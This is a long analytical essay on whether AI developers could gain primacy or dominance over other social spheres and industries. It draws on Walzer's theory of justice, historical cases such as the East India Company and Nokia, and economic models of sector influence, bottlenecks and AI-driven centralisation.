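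Both sides accept that the economy leads, so the dispute is mostly about the order of explanation. Sparsam's argument about money is weaker than it seems, because being unable to leave a sphere doesn't show that it leads the others. People can't leave the law either, and Sparsam notes that Pahl has made the same claim for law. Schimank's argument has a similar gap, because a shared need for money supports primacy only if the other spheres depend on the economy more than it depends on them. Hospitals need money, but firms need healthy workers, enforceable contracts and roads.

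A need gives a person or firm power only if they can withhold what is needed. Nobody can withhold money in general, because a bank that refuses a loan or a ministry that cuts a grant doesn't control the other sources. Advanced AI could be different, because it has few suppliers and they can refuse specific customers. If courts, hospitals and ministries came to need AI as they now need money, a few firms would have a kind of leverage that the economy as a whole has never had. Open-weight models would limit that leverage as long as they stayed only a few months behind the leading models and users could get the chips to run them.

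### Walzer on monopoly and dominance

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer asked how a society should distribute goods such as money, office, education, honour and political power. He called a good monopolised when one person or group holds it against all rivals, and dominant when people who have it can get many other goods simply because they have it. Monopoly and dominance are independent. The only maker of a rare violin string has a monopoly that gives them no influence over anything else, while money can be dominant even in a society where millions of people own some.

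Breaking a monopoly may leave dominance intact. Suppose a government divides all money equally, but money can still buy schooling, verdicts and votes. Through trade and luck, some people will soon have more money than others, and they will use it to buy these other goods. The government can keep redistributing, but then it needs a great deal of power, and political power becomes the good that everybody fights over. If it equalises schooling instead, success at school may become the new way to get everything else. Walzer concluded that critics of inequality had worried too much about monopoly. He would let some people be much richer or more honoured than others, provided they could not convert an advantage in one sphere into advantages in the rest.

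Societies prevent conversion by blocking certain exchanges, such as the sale of votes or court verdicts. Walzer's example of an exchange that should have been blocked is the American Civil War rule that let a drafted man pay $300 to stay at home. The problem was that money bought exemption from a duty that citizens were supposed to share, even though nobody had a monopoly on the exemption and anyone with $300 could buy it.

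Walzer's distinction separates two AI policies that people easily confuse: breaking up a dominant developer and limiting what AI capability can win. An antitrust authority could split one leading developer into five. Customers would gain, and each of the five would find it harder to threaten anyone, because a customer refused by one could go to another. But if whoever could afford the best model regularly won lawsuits, elections and university places, AI capability would still be a dominant good in Walzer's sense. To change that, courts, electoral authorities and universities would need rules on how much advantage a better model may give.

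Walzer's objection is moral, but readers can reject his view of justice and still keep the distinction. He also means something stronger by "dominance" than Jessop does. When money buys a verdict, payment has replaced the legal standard, whereas officials who consider how markets will react are still making a political decision.

### Working definitions

Primacy means that one sphere or sector influences the others more than they influence it, but the others still make decisions by their own standards. Dominance means that one sphere, sector or firm can determine what happens in the others because its standards or commands replace theirs. By these definitions, Jessop's ecological dominance is a form of primacy. Monopoly is exclusive control of one good or market, and it can occur with primacy, with dominance or with neither.

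Primacy and dominance differ in who decides and by what standard, so a very large influence isn't automatically dominance. A drug company that pays for most research on a disease has a huge effect on what doctors know about it. That influence is primacy if results the company dislikes still get published and doctors act on them. A much smaller company that can make one journal suppress one trial has dominance, though only over that journal.

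Many real cases fall in between. *Capitalism and the Capitalist Type of State* describes reforms that lead doctors, teachers and scientists to consider the financial side of decisions that they still make by professional standards. If a hospital chooses the cheaper of two equally effective treatments, it uses cost only to decide between medically acceptable options, which still counts as primacy. If it gives patients a treatment that its doctors consider worse because that treatment earns more, it puts revenue above the medical standard. A hospital can do both in the same week, so it makes little sense to ask whether medicine as a whole has kept its independence without specifying which decisions one means.

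Offers are harder to classify when refusing them would be ruinous. A university that would close without a donor's money is still formally free to refuse the donor's conditions. But if the donor uses the university's dependence to choose its professors, and the university accepts every time, that freedom has no practical effect. It seems best to count this as dominance over appointments, even though the donor has given no order.

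Jessop uses a separate term, "economic domination", for the power of a group of capitalists, a cartel or even a single firm to impose its immediate interests on other businesses. He argues that this power has a limit, because a firm that lives at the expense of all the others reduces the total profit available and eventually provokes a crisis. Economic domination can become dominance as defined here, but the dominant firm still needs productive customers.

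### A company town, a theocracy and a war economy

Walzer discussed the town of Pullman, which George Pullman's railway-carriage company built south of Chicago in the 1880s. The company owned the houses, the shops and the church building, so residents had no landlord except their employer. After the financial panic of 1893, the company cut wages but not rents. Its workers went on strike in 1894, and the strike spread across the railways until the federal government sent troops and broke it.

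The company dominated the town. Its management made the decisions of a landlord, a shopkeeper and, to a large extent, a town council, and made them for the company's purposes. The company was much less dominant outside the town, where it benefited from the troops but did not command them. In 1898 the Supreme Court of Illinois ordered it to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing, because its charter gave it no right to own a town. A firm can therefore be dominant in one place and remain subject to the law of the state around it.

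Theocracies are a less clear case of one sphere's dominance than they first seem. *Capitalism and the Capitalist Type of State* lists them, along with national security states and apartheid, among societies more or less unified by a single principle, but adds that some elements always escape the principle. Iran after the 1979 revolution fits this description. A council that included senior clerics could reject any law it found contrary to Islam, so a religious standard could overrule parliament. But in January 1988 Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's leader, used his religious authority to put political need above religious duty, declaring that the needs of the Islamic state took priority even over prayer, fasting and pilgrimage.

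It is hard to tell from this whether religion dominated politics or politics had begun to dominate religion. The definitions can't settle the question for the country as a whole, because the same few people held both religious and political authority, but they can be applied to particular decisions. Religion dominated when the council struck down a bill on religious grounds, and politics dominated when the leader set aside a religious duty for reasons of state.

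In a war economy, government orders temporarily replace prices in some decisions. In February 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars, and manufacturers turned to tanks, engines and aircraft. Until 1945, buyers' willingness to pay for cars hardly mattered. Jessop describes such periods as short-term primacy for politics, but politics was dominant over what the car factories made until the emergency ended. Managers still decided much about how to make these goods, and their companies earned profits on government contracts, so the economy otherwise continued to run on payment.

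### The East India Company

The English East India Company is probably the best historical evidence that a business can rule. Merchants founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1765, after its private army had won control of Bengal, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and neighbouring provinces. It soon governed them as well. It used Bengal's taxes to buy Indian cloth for sale in Britain, and it kept collecting them during the famine of 1769–70, which by most estimates killed more than a million people. The Company ruled by a commercial standard instead of whatever standards a government of Bengal would otherwise have used, and any plausible definition of dominance has to include that.

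A defender of Luhmann might answer that the Company had entered politics. The sociologist Renn makes a related point about present-day states in *Einheit der Politik*, arguing that if politics loses control of power to the economy, then strictly speaking the economy is now doing politics itself. That is a fair description of Bengal, where merchants levied taxes and commanded soldiers. But it doesn't help the people they taxed, because one organisation worked in both spheres and ran politics for the benefit of the economy. In such a case, the separation of spheres depends on somebody being able to stop the organisation, and hardly anybody in Bengal could.

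In Britain the Company was weaker. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and it lobbied hard, but in 1772 it ran out of cash and had to ask the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the following year and began to regulate it. From 1784 a government board supervised its rule in India. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the government of India from the Company to the Crown.

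The order of these events supports Walzer's point. The Company lost its Indian trade monopoly 45 years before it lost its rule, and for the last 25 of those years it governed a large part of India without trading at all. By then its power rested on taxes and soldiers, which it kept after losing the monopoly. The Company was dominant in Bengal for most of a century, while in London it remained a powerful company that ministers could regulate and eventually strip of its territories. This matters for AI because a firm can dominate somewhere else without dominating its home government, and that government can take a very long time to act.

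### arXiv's limit on submissions

arXiv is an online archive where scientists post papers, usually before journal peer review. Moderators, many of them volunteers, check whether each paper is suitable before it appears. arXiv had to adapt to AI, and on 1 October 2026 it made its own rule limiting each submitter to two papers a month.

In Jessop's terms, the AI sector made a problem and science had to take it. AI tools had made papers much easier to write but not equally easy to check, and the extra work fell to arXiv's volunteers and staff rather than to AI companies. This is an example of primacy because the influence ran mostly in one direction, but arXiv still chose the remedy, and no AI company's commercial standard decided which papers were worth posting. It would look more like dominance if arXiv had let a company's model choose the papers and moderators could no longer overrule it.

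People who decide by their own rules can still decide badly. The per-person limit on submissions applies equally to a productive scientist with three good papers and to someone who has generated thirty bad ones, and it can't hold down the total if more people submit.

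## How far one sector can move a whole economy

Influence is easier to measure inside the economy than in courts or laboratories. Economists can ask how much gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, would change if one sector became more productive or stopped working. A sector that could have little effect on GDP is unlikely to have primacy over the rest of the economy, let alone over politics or science. But a large effect on GDP doesn't establish primacy, because a sector can have one without anybody in it choosing what the effect will be.

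### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the American economist Charles Hulten proved a surprisingly simple result. To a first approximation, a sector's productivity gain raises GDP by the size of the gain times the sector's sales divided by GDP. Economists call that ratio the sector's Domar weight, after Evsey Domar. In symbols,

Δ ln Y ≈ λ₁ Δ ln A₁ + λ₂ Δ ln A₂ + …

where Y is GDP, A₁ is the productivity of the first sector and λ₁ is its Domar weight.

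Suppose steelmakers sell $50 million of steel in an economy with a GDP of $1 billion, so their weight is 5%. If they become 1% more productive, they can make the same steel with $0.5 million less labour, coal and ore. In an efficient economy, the price of these inputs equals the value of what they would produce elsewhere, so other firms can use them to make another $0.5 million of goods. GDP rises by 0.05%, which is 5% of 1%, regardless of who buys the steel or what they build with it.

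Domar weights add up to more than 100% because sales include goods that one firm sells to another. If a baker buys flour for $1 and sells the bread for $3, total sales are $4 but GDP is only $3. A 1% productivity gain at both the mill and the bakery therefore raises output by about 1.33%, since the baker gets cheaper flour and also makes more bread from it.

By this measure, AI developers are still small. Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026 was about 0.2% of US GDP. If the company became ten times as productive, the theorem implies that GDP would rise by less than half a per cent. That prediction may be wrong, because the theorem holds only for small changes in an efficient economy.

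### What happens when the change is large

If a sector with a Domar weight of 0.2 becomes ten times as productive, the log form of the theorem implies that GDP rises by about 58% (0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 0.46, and e^0.46 ≈ 1.58). This assumes that buyers keep spending a fifth of their money on the sector's output however cheap it gets.

Suppose instead that the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. A hundred workers make 100 units of output, and 20 of them do the sector's work. After the improvement, two workers can do what the 20 did, and the other 18 spread out over all the tasks. Each unit of output now takes 0.82 of a worker instead of one, so the hundred workers make 100 / 0.82 = 122 units, an increase of only 22%. Even if the sector became infinitely productive, a unit would still take 0.8 of a worker, so output could never rise by more than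 25%.

| Sector's productivity, compared with before | Change in output if its share of spending stays at 20% | Change in output if tasks come in fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | +1.9% | +1.9% |
| 2 times | +15% | +11% |
| 10 times | +58% | +22% |
| 100 times | +151% | +25% |
| One half | −13% | −17% |
| One tenth | −37% | −64% |

The two assumptions give nearly the same answer for a 10% improvement, which is why Hulten's theorem works well in ordinary years. They diverge for large changes because the sector's weight in the economy shifts. In the fixed-proportions case, the sector employs 20% of workers at the start and 2.4% after the tenfold improvement. As its productivity rises, the sector becomes a smaller part of the economy, so further progress there adds less and less to the whole.

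The other 80% of the work is now a bottleneck that limits total output however productive the sector becomes. The last two rows of the table show that when tasks are hard to replace, a sector's failure can do far more damage than its improvement can do good. This is an economic version of Luhmann's idea that a sphere leads when nothing else can make up for its failure.

Oil is the standard example. Sharp rises in the oil price came before almost all US recessions, although the oil industry looked much too small to cause them (Marginal Revolution, *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal*, 2017). According to NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, spending on oil rose from around 2% of GDP in 1970 to about 7.5% at the end of the decade. Oil's share of GDP grew as oil became scarce because people could not easily drive or heat their homes with something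 else, so they paid more. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extended Hulten's theorem to include such changes in share, which almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

The same correction matters when productivity is rising. Sectors where productivity grows slowly, such as many personal services, tend to take up a growing share of spending as fast-improving sectors get cheaper. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that it reduced total US productivity growth from 1948 to 2014 by 20 percentage points.

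### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 paper. They treated AI as the latest stage of automation and argued that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve may hold back growth, even if machines do everything else extremely well.

Charles Jones has since developed the argument with Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the hard tasks "weak links" and combine the output of all tasks with the formula

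Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, and at σ = 1 each keeps a constant share of spending. Jones and Tonetti assume a value below one. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If people do 10 units of each task, output is 5. If a machine then does 100 units of the first task, output rises to about 9. Even an infinite amount of the first task would raise output only to 10, because output can't exceed the amount of the second task, which people still do.

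Automation still matters. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital together) up to 2023. Machines got better at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did, so the gain came from moving successive tasks from people to machines. To estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, which they call a "heroic measurement". I wouldn't rely on the exact percentage, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it.

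Weak links also make an economy easier to harm. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of its risks forward, since an attacker has to break only one link. For example, someone who used an AI system to shut down the payment network would stop a great deal of trade outside banking.

### Single firms and supply networks

Economists used to assume that one firm's luck hardly matters to a large economy, because good and bad years at different firms cancel out. If a million equal firms each have a typical yearly shock of 12%, GDP varies by only 12% divided by the square root of a million, or 0.012%. In 2011 Xavier Gabaix pointed out that real firms are nothing like equal. His "granular hypothesis" is that shocks to the largest firms cause a good part of the ups and downs of GDP. If firms' shocks are independent and equally large,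 then

σ_GDP = σ_firm × √(Σ (Sᵢ/GDP)²),

where Sᵢ is the sales of firm i. The term under the root resembles the Herfindahl index, except that it divides each firm's sales by GDP instead of by the size of its market.

Suppose one firm has sales worth 5% of GDP and all the others are tiny. A typical 12% shock to that firm moves GDP by 0.6% (12% × 0.05), fifty times as much as the combined effect of independent 12% shocks to every firm in an economy of a million equal firms. Gabaix estimated that shocks to the 100 largest US firms explain about a third of the variation in US output growth. By the same formula, a 12% shock to a company of Anthropic's size in August 2026 would move US GDP by about 0.02%.

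A year later, Daron Acemoglu, Vasco Carvalho, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi explained how a sector can get such a large weight. They modelled an economy as a network of industries that buy from one another. If all industries supply roughly the same number of others, shocks still average out as the number of industries grows. But if a few industries supply nearly everyone, a bad year for one of them raises costs throughout the economy, however many industries there are. Shocks can also spread from a supplier's supplier. In 2008 the head of Ford asked Congress to help Ford's rivals General Motors and Chrysler because he feared their collapse would bankrupt suppliers that Ford also used.

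In Acemoglu et al.'s model, an industry's influence equals its Domar weight, which is its sales divided by GDP. This weight already includes the effects on every customer down the line, so adding a separate network effect would count them twice. The network matters separately only when shocks are large or customers have no good substitute, as may well be the case with Nvidia's chips.

### Railways

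Railways were a major general-purpose investment of the 19th century, and economists have argued for sixty years about how much they added to the economy. In 1964 Robert Fogel asked what it would have cost in 1890 to move the same American freight by canal, river and wagon. He estimated that railways saved about 2.7% of national product on shipping agricultural goods, far less than most historians had assumed. Waterways were a fairly good substitute, so the country could have managed without trains.

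Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck returned to the question in 2016 with a new method and much better data. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of US counties, and from these how easily each county could reach markets elsewhere. Land was worth more where access had improved. They estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of farmland by 60%. This amounts to an annual loss of only about 3.2% of national product, almost the same as Fogel's estimate.

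Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg then studied manufacturing and found that without railways, US productivity in 1890 would have been roughly a quarter lower. Their estimate differs from earlier ones mainly because they didn't assume that the economy was efficient. Suppose a mill owner could turn another $1 of wood and labour into $1.20 of goods, but can't borrow the dollar or limits output to keep prices high. When a railway brings new customers and the mill expands, the country gains the extra 20 cents as well as the cheaper transport. Fogel's method and Hulten's theorem both leave out those 20 cents. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that most of the gain came from this kind of expansion rather than from factories getting better at what they did.

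The result depends heavily on the size of these gaps between cost and value, which nobody can observe directly. Still, it gives a credible reason to think that a technology can matter several times more than its sales suggest. AI could have a similar effect if, for instance, it let productive firms grow where a lack of skilled staff had held them back.

### Nokia

Finland depended on Nokia about as much as any rich country has depended on one technology company. According to ETLA, a Finnish economic research institute, Nokia accounted for about a quarter of the country's growth between 1998 and 2007. It was also responsible for about 30% of Finland's research spending and nearly a fifth of its exports.

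Nokia's share of Finland's GDP peaked at about 4% in 2000, but its share of the country's growth was far larger. A firm's contribution to growth is its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate, so a company with 4% of GDP that grows by 40% in a year adds 1.6 percentage points to national growth. Nokia added that much in 2000. When such a firm's sales fall, it lowers national growth in the same way.

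Nokia's phone business declined soon after Apple and Google changed what people expected of a phone, and in 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its handset business to Microsoft. Finnish GDP dropped by about 8% in the 2009 financial crisis, shrank again for three years from 2012, and took around a decade to return to its 2008 level. Nokia's decline was only part of the cause. Demand for paper, another big Finnish export, was also falling, and trade with Russia collapsed after 2014.

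How much one company can move an economy depends heavily on the size of the country. In the United States, a company with Nokia's sales would have been a negligible part of the national accounts. A leading AI company would need many times Nokia's revenue to affect US growth as much as Nokia affected Finland's, though it could have that effect much sooner in a small host country.

### What AI investment adds to US growth

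AI companies and their suppliers now spend enough to show up clearly in the national accounts. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts investment in data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of US GDP. But much of the equipment is imported, and GDP counts only what a country produces. If a US company imports a server for $1 million, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports, which leaves GDP unchanged.

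Estimates of AI's share of growth depend heavily on how they account for imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. In the first quarter of 2026, the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. By this method, AI-related investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of that growth, after 0.45 points were subtracted for imports (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). That is about 35% of growth, compared with about 56% before subtracting imports.

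Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, finds that computers and software accounted for 44% of growth in the year to the second quarter before subtracting imports, and 36% after. He puts AI's share at about a third, because some of the computers and software have nothing to do with AI.

The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculated that AI-related imports roughly cancelled out AI investment, leaving AI's net contribution to growth near zero. Part of the drop from a third in the spring comes from the method, because Econbrowser also subtracts imported semiconductors. A share that can change this much within months is a poor guide to how much an economy depends on AI.

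The Russian newspaper Kommersant wrongly inferred from the same quarter's data that AI investment was holding back the US economy. Its article *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reported an estimate that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 points off growth. But subtracting those imports only cancels out investment that statisticians had already counted. Without the boom, both the investment and the imports would have been smaller.

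These shares are accounting figures, so they don't show what would have happened without AI. Furman tried to estimate that with the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumed that three quarters of it went on imports, and estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% since mid-2024. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders spend more, brought the estimate to 0.6%.

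The extra demand also reduces activity elsewhere. The US economy was already near full employment, so in the model the central bank raises interest rates and homebuilders cut back. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has in fact fallen, from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. If the buildout and the gains in AI shares both disappeared, growth in the following year would be about half a percentage point lower in Furman's model, which would be painful but far less severe than what happened to Finland.

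### What AI adds to productivity

Building a data centre raises GDP even if the centre is never used. AI's lasting economic effect depends on whether people produce more with it, and so far there is little sign in the national figures that they do.

US output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most of this improvement began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect has been small. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that industries that use more AI have faster productivity growth, but that this explains little of the national pickup, most of which comes from a few industries.

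The lack of visible gains from AI in economic statistics is weak evidence about its future effects, because most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and firms took years to reorganise around electricity and computers. Statisticians may also miss some gains. If an accountant uses AI to do the same work for half the price, the measured value of accounting can fall even though clients are better off.

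The best-known low forecast rests on Hulten's theorem. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably take over or assist with about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by around 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. This result is only as reliable as the guess about how many tasks AI will reach. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach with different inputs and got 0.7 points a year. Acemoglu took his cost savings from experiments with early chatbots and coding assistants. Agents can now do work that those tools could not attempt, so his inputs look much too low for 2026.

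### Software as a test of bottlenecks

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because developers took up AI early and leave a record of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared their later output.

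Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gains were smaller at each later stage of development, with the number of projects developers worked on rising by 50% and releases of finished software by 30%.

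Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means the two are needed in close to fixed proportions. Somebody still has to review the code, test it and decide that it is ready. A person is also needed to release the software, because the agents that work alone can't do it themselves (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*). This technical limit applies to the products of the time, and companies could remove it fairly easily if they trusted the results.

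Customers were a further bottleneck. The number of new apps rose in most of the four large app stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps did not. Either many of the new apps were poor, or users have limited time to find and try them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit. Even so, it is the most direct evidence yet that a very large gain in one task can lead to only a modest gain in the final product.

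### If AI could do nearly every task

People who expect explosive growth can accept the worked example. With fixed proportions, if machines do a share s of the work at no cost, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its original level. This limit is 1.25 for a share of 20%, 2 for 50%, 10 for 90% and 100 for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies potential output by ten, while the first 20% adds only a quarter. We should therefore expect slow growth in the early stages of automation, whether or not explosive growth follows.

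AI could move the whole economy further by speeding up research. If AI designs better chips and better AI, and these speed up the next round of research, each improvement arrives sooner than the last. As long as people have to do part of the work, their number and speed limit the process. In the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, growth can become explosive once machines do everything in both production and research. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already speed up research and development, and they cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

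Jones and Tonetti don't rule out explosive growth. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its past pace. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite incomes are impossible, but the date indicates how long the last weak links take to disappear even on generous assumptions.

Critics think Jones's assumptions are too conservative. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

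Past automation is a doubtful guide to this, since no earlier machine could learn new tasks as broadly as current AI does. But the remaining tasks may be the slowest to automate. A drug trial has to wait to see whether patients recover, a power station takes years to build, and the law may require a human doctor or judge. Mathematics has none of these delays, which is probably one reason AI has advanced so quickly there. It would be better evidence if finished output rose about as much as AI's own output, first in software and then in fields that depend on physical work.

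## Whether control of AI brings control of other industries

Hospitals, banks and farms can buy access to AI models and still decide for themselves what to offer, whom to serve and what to charge. An AI supplier controls an industry if it can make those decisions itself or choose which of its customers survive. Sales are a poor measure of this control, because a supplier can sell a great deal to an industry without having either power.

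### Electricity and computing

Economists call a technology general-purpose if most industries can use it, it keeps improving for decades, and its users build their own inventions with it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the idea in a 1995 paper, using the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) classifies AI as a general-purpose technology too.

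By 1929 electric motors supplied nearly 80% of the mechanical power in US factories, yet power companies didn't make cars or cloth. One company's current was as good as another's, and a large factory could generate its own. From 1907 US states set up commissions that controlled electricity rates and required companies to serve everyone in their area, so a power company couldn't cut off one mill to help another. Electricity also came with no knowledge of its users' trades. Factory owners took decades to learn how to arrange their buildings around small motors, and they kept that knowledge.

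IBM made most of the mainframes of the 1960s, and banks and airlines depended on them, but IBM didn't set interest rates or fares. In 1969, under antitrust pressure, it began to sell software separately from its machines, which opened a market for independent software firms. Suppliers have sometimes taken over markets close to their own, however. Many power companies owned the streetcar lines that bought their electricity, and Microsoft used its control of Windows to help its own word processor, spreadsheet and browser displace the market leaders.

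AI may be different because a model can do part of the customer's work. 虎嗅网's *AI大厂进入相互设防阶段* (2026), a Chinese survey of press reports on the large AI companies, contrasts this with cloud computing, where a company rents servers but keeps its data and business in its own systems. A company that calls a model is instead buying an ability. If a developer's model drafts contracts for a legal software company, the developer already has much of what it would need to sell the same service.

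### How AI could move decisions to the centre

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is local, scattered among many people, and often hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to this argument if AI can do all the cognitive work that people do.

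The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in one chain. The three parties first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join. A manager who owns a café could earn something without the headquarters, which raises the manager's share and so the reward for effort.

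Let v be what a little more effort by a manager adds when the manager works with the headquarters and one café. If the headquarters directs both cafés together, the same effort adds λv, where λ measures the gain from coordination. If the manager works alone with one café, it adds only αv. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for effort is λv/6 if the headquarters owns the cafés and v/6 + αv/2 if the manager owns one. Central ownership therefore gives the manager the stronger incentive when

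λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers could get a fifth of the value on their own (α = 0.2), coordination would have to raise the return on effort by more than 60%. Owning the cafés never reduces the headquarters' incentive to make an effort, so the whole chain does better under central ownership whenever this condition holds.

The model represents Hayek's point as knowledge that only a café's manager can own. If a café is worthless without this knowledge, the headquarters gains nothing from owning both cafés, because the second is useless to it unless the second manager takes part. But a manager without a café cannot earn anything alone, so local ownership is better however large λ is. AI turns the manager's knowledge into data, for instance from sales records and recorded conversations. The headquarters can own this data along with the café, so the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

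The headquarters also has to be able to use all this information. If there are N cafés and it can follow only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés, α = 0.2 and a headquarters that can follow 25 of them, λ has to exceed 4.8. If AI lets the headquarters follow all 100, λ only has to exceed 1.2.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. But in their model, decisions move to the headquarters of the firm that uses AI. A supermarket chain could take every decision away from its store managers without handing any to its AI supplier. The supplier would gain control of those decisions only if the chain's know-how also passed to it, and their model doesn't cover that case.

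### What happened in retailing

Most of the early evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review comes from retail. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. US retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. Across industries, firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

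This fits the predictions, but most of it happened before modern AI, and shoppers may have moved to the chains simply because they were cheaper. It is also evidence against supplier control, because Walmart used computers to take decisions away from its own store managers and bargain harder with manufacturers, and no computer company gained control of Walmart.

Some decisions may stay local even with very capable AI. Models have little data on rare cases, such as unusual diseases. A controller on Earth can't steer a Mars rover in real time, because a signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way. Laws can require a licensed doctor or pilot, and people may want a human judge even if a machine would decide equally well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy, though they think local decisions may do better in turbulent periods. Headquarters' knowledge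 could also become easier to copy, which would help independent cafés do without a headquarters.

### Which firms gain from adopting AI

Larger firms won't necessarily keep their advantage once every firm has AI. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) model firms that must pay a fixed cost before they can use AI. At first, only the more productive firms, which are also the larger ones, sell enough to justify that cost.

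Cheaper AI has two opposite effects on concentration. Large firms that already use it cut their costs and take customers from the rest, which raises concentration, but some smaller firms start using it too and win customers back. In the model, concentration rises until about 15% of firms have adopted AI, and falls after that. A Census Bureau survey found that about 18% of US businesses used AI around the end of 2025, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall from here. Adoption may be past the peak by only a small margin, since the rate in their calibrated model is 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak. Some surveys of executives find that around 70% of firms use AI, and if those are closer to the truth, adoption is well past the peak.

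The effect of AI adoption on markups, the gap between a firm's price and the cost of making one more unit, depends on why adoption spreads. If AI gets cheaper, average markups keep rising because adopters' costs fall by more than their prices. If AI gets easier to install, average markups rise at first, then fall as smaller firms with low markups gain market share.

Firooz and colleagues used the share of an industry's job advertisements that asked for AI skills as a proxy for AI adoption. Between 2010 and 2018, when this share grew by one standard deviation more than average, the largest firm's share of the industry's sales also grew by about eight percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025 the link was close to zero, although markups still rose more where adoption rose more. These are correlations across fewer than 90 industries, but they are some evidence against the view that AI always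 makes industries more concentrated.

The model assumes that new AI suppliers keep entering the market until their profits just cover the cost of entry. No supplier can dominate under that assumption, so the model applies to competition among users of AI only while the AI market itself stays competitive.

### Setting prices

Athey and Scott Morton assume the opposite, that a country buys all its AI from one foreign monopolist. The monopolist can charge for each use, which raises its customers' costs and prices, or charge a fixed fee for access, which reduces the number of firms that can survive.

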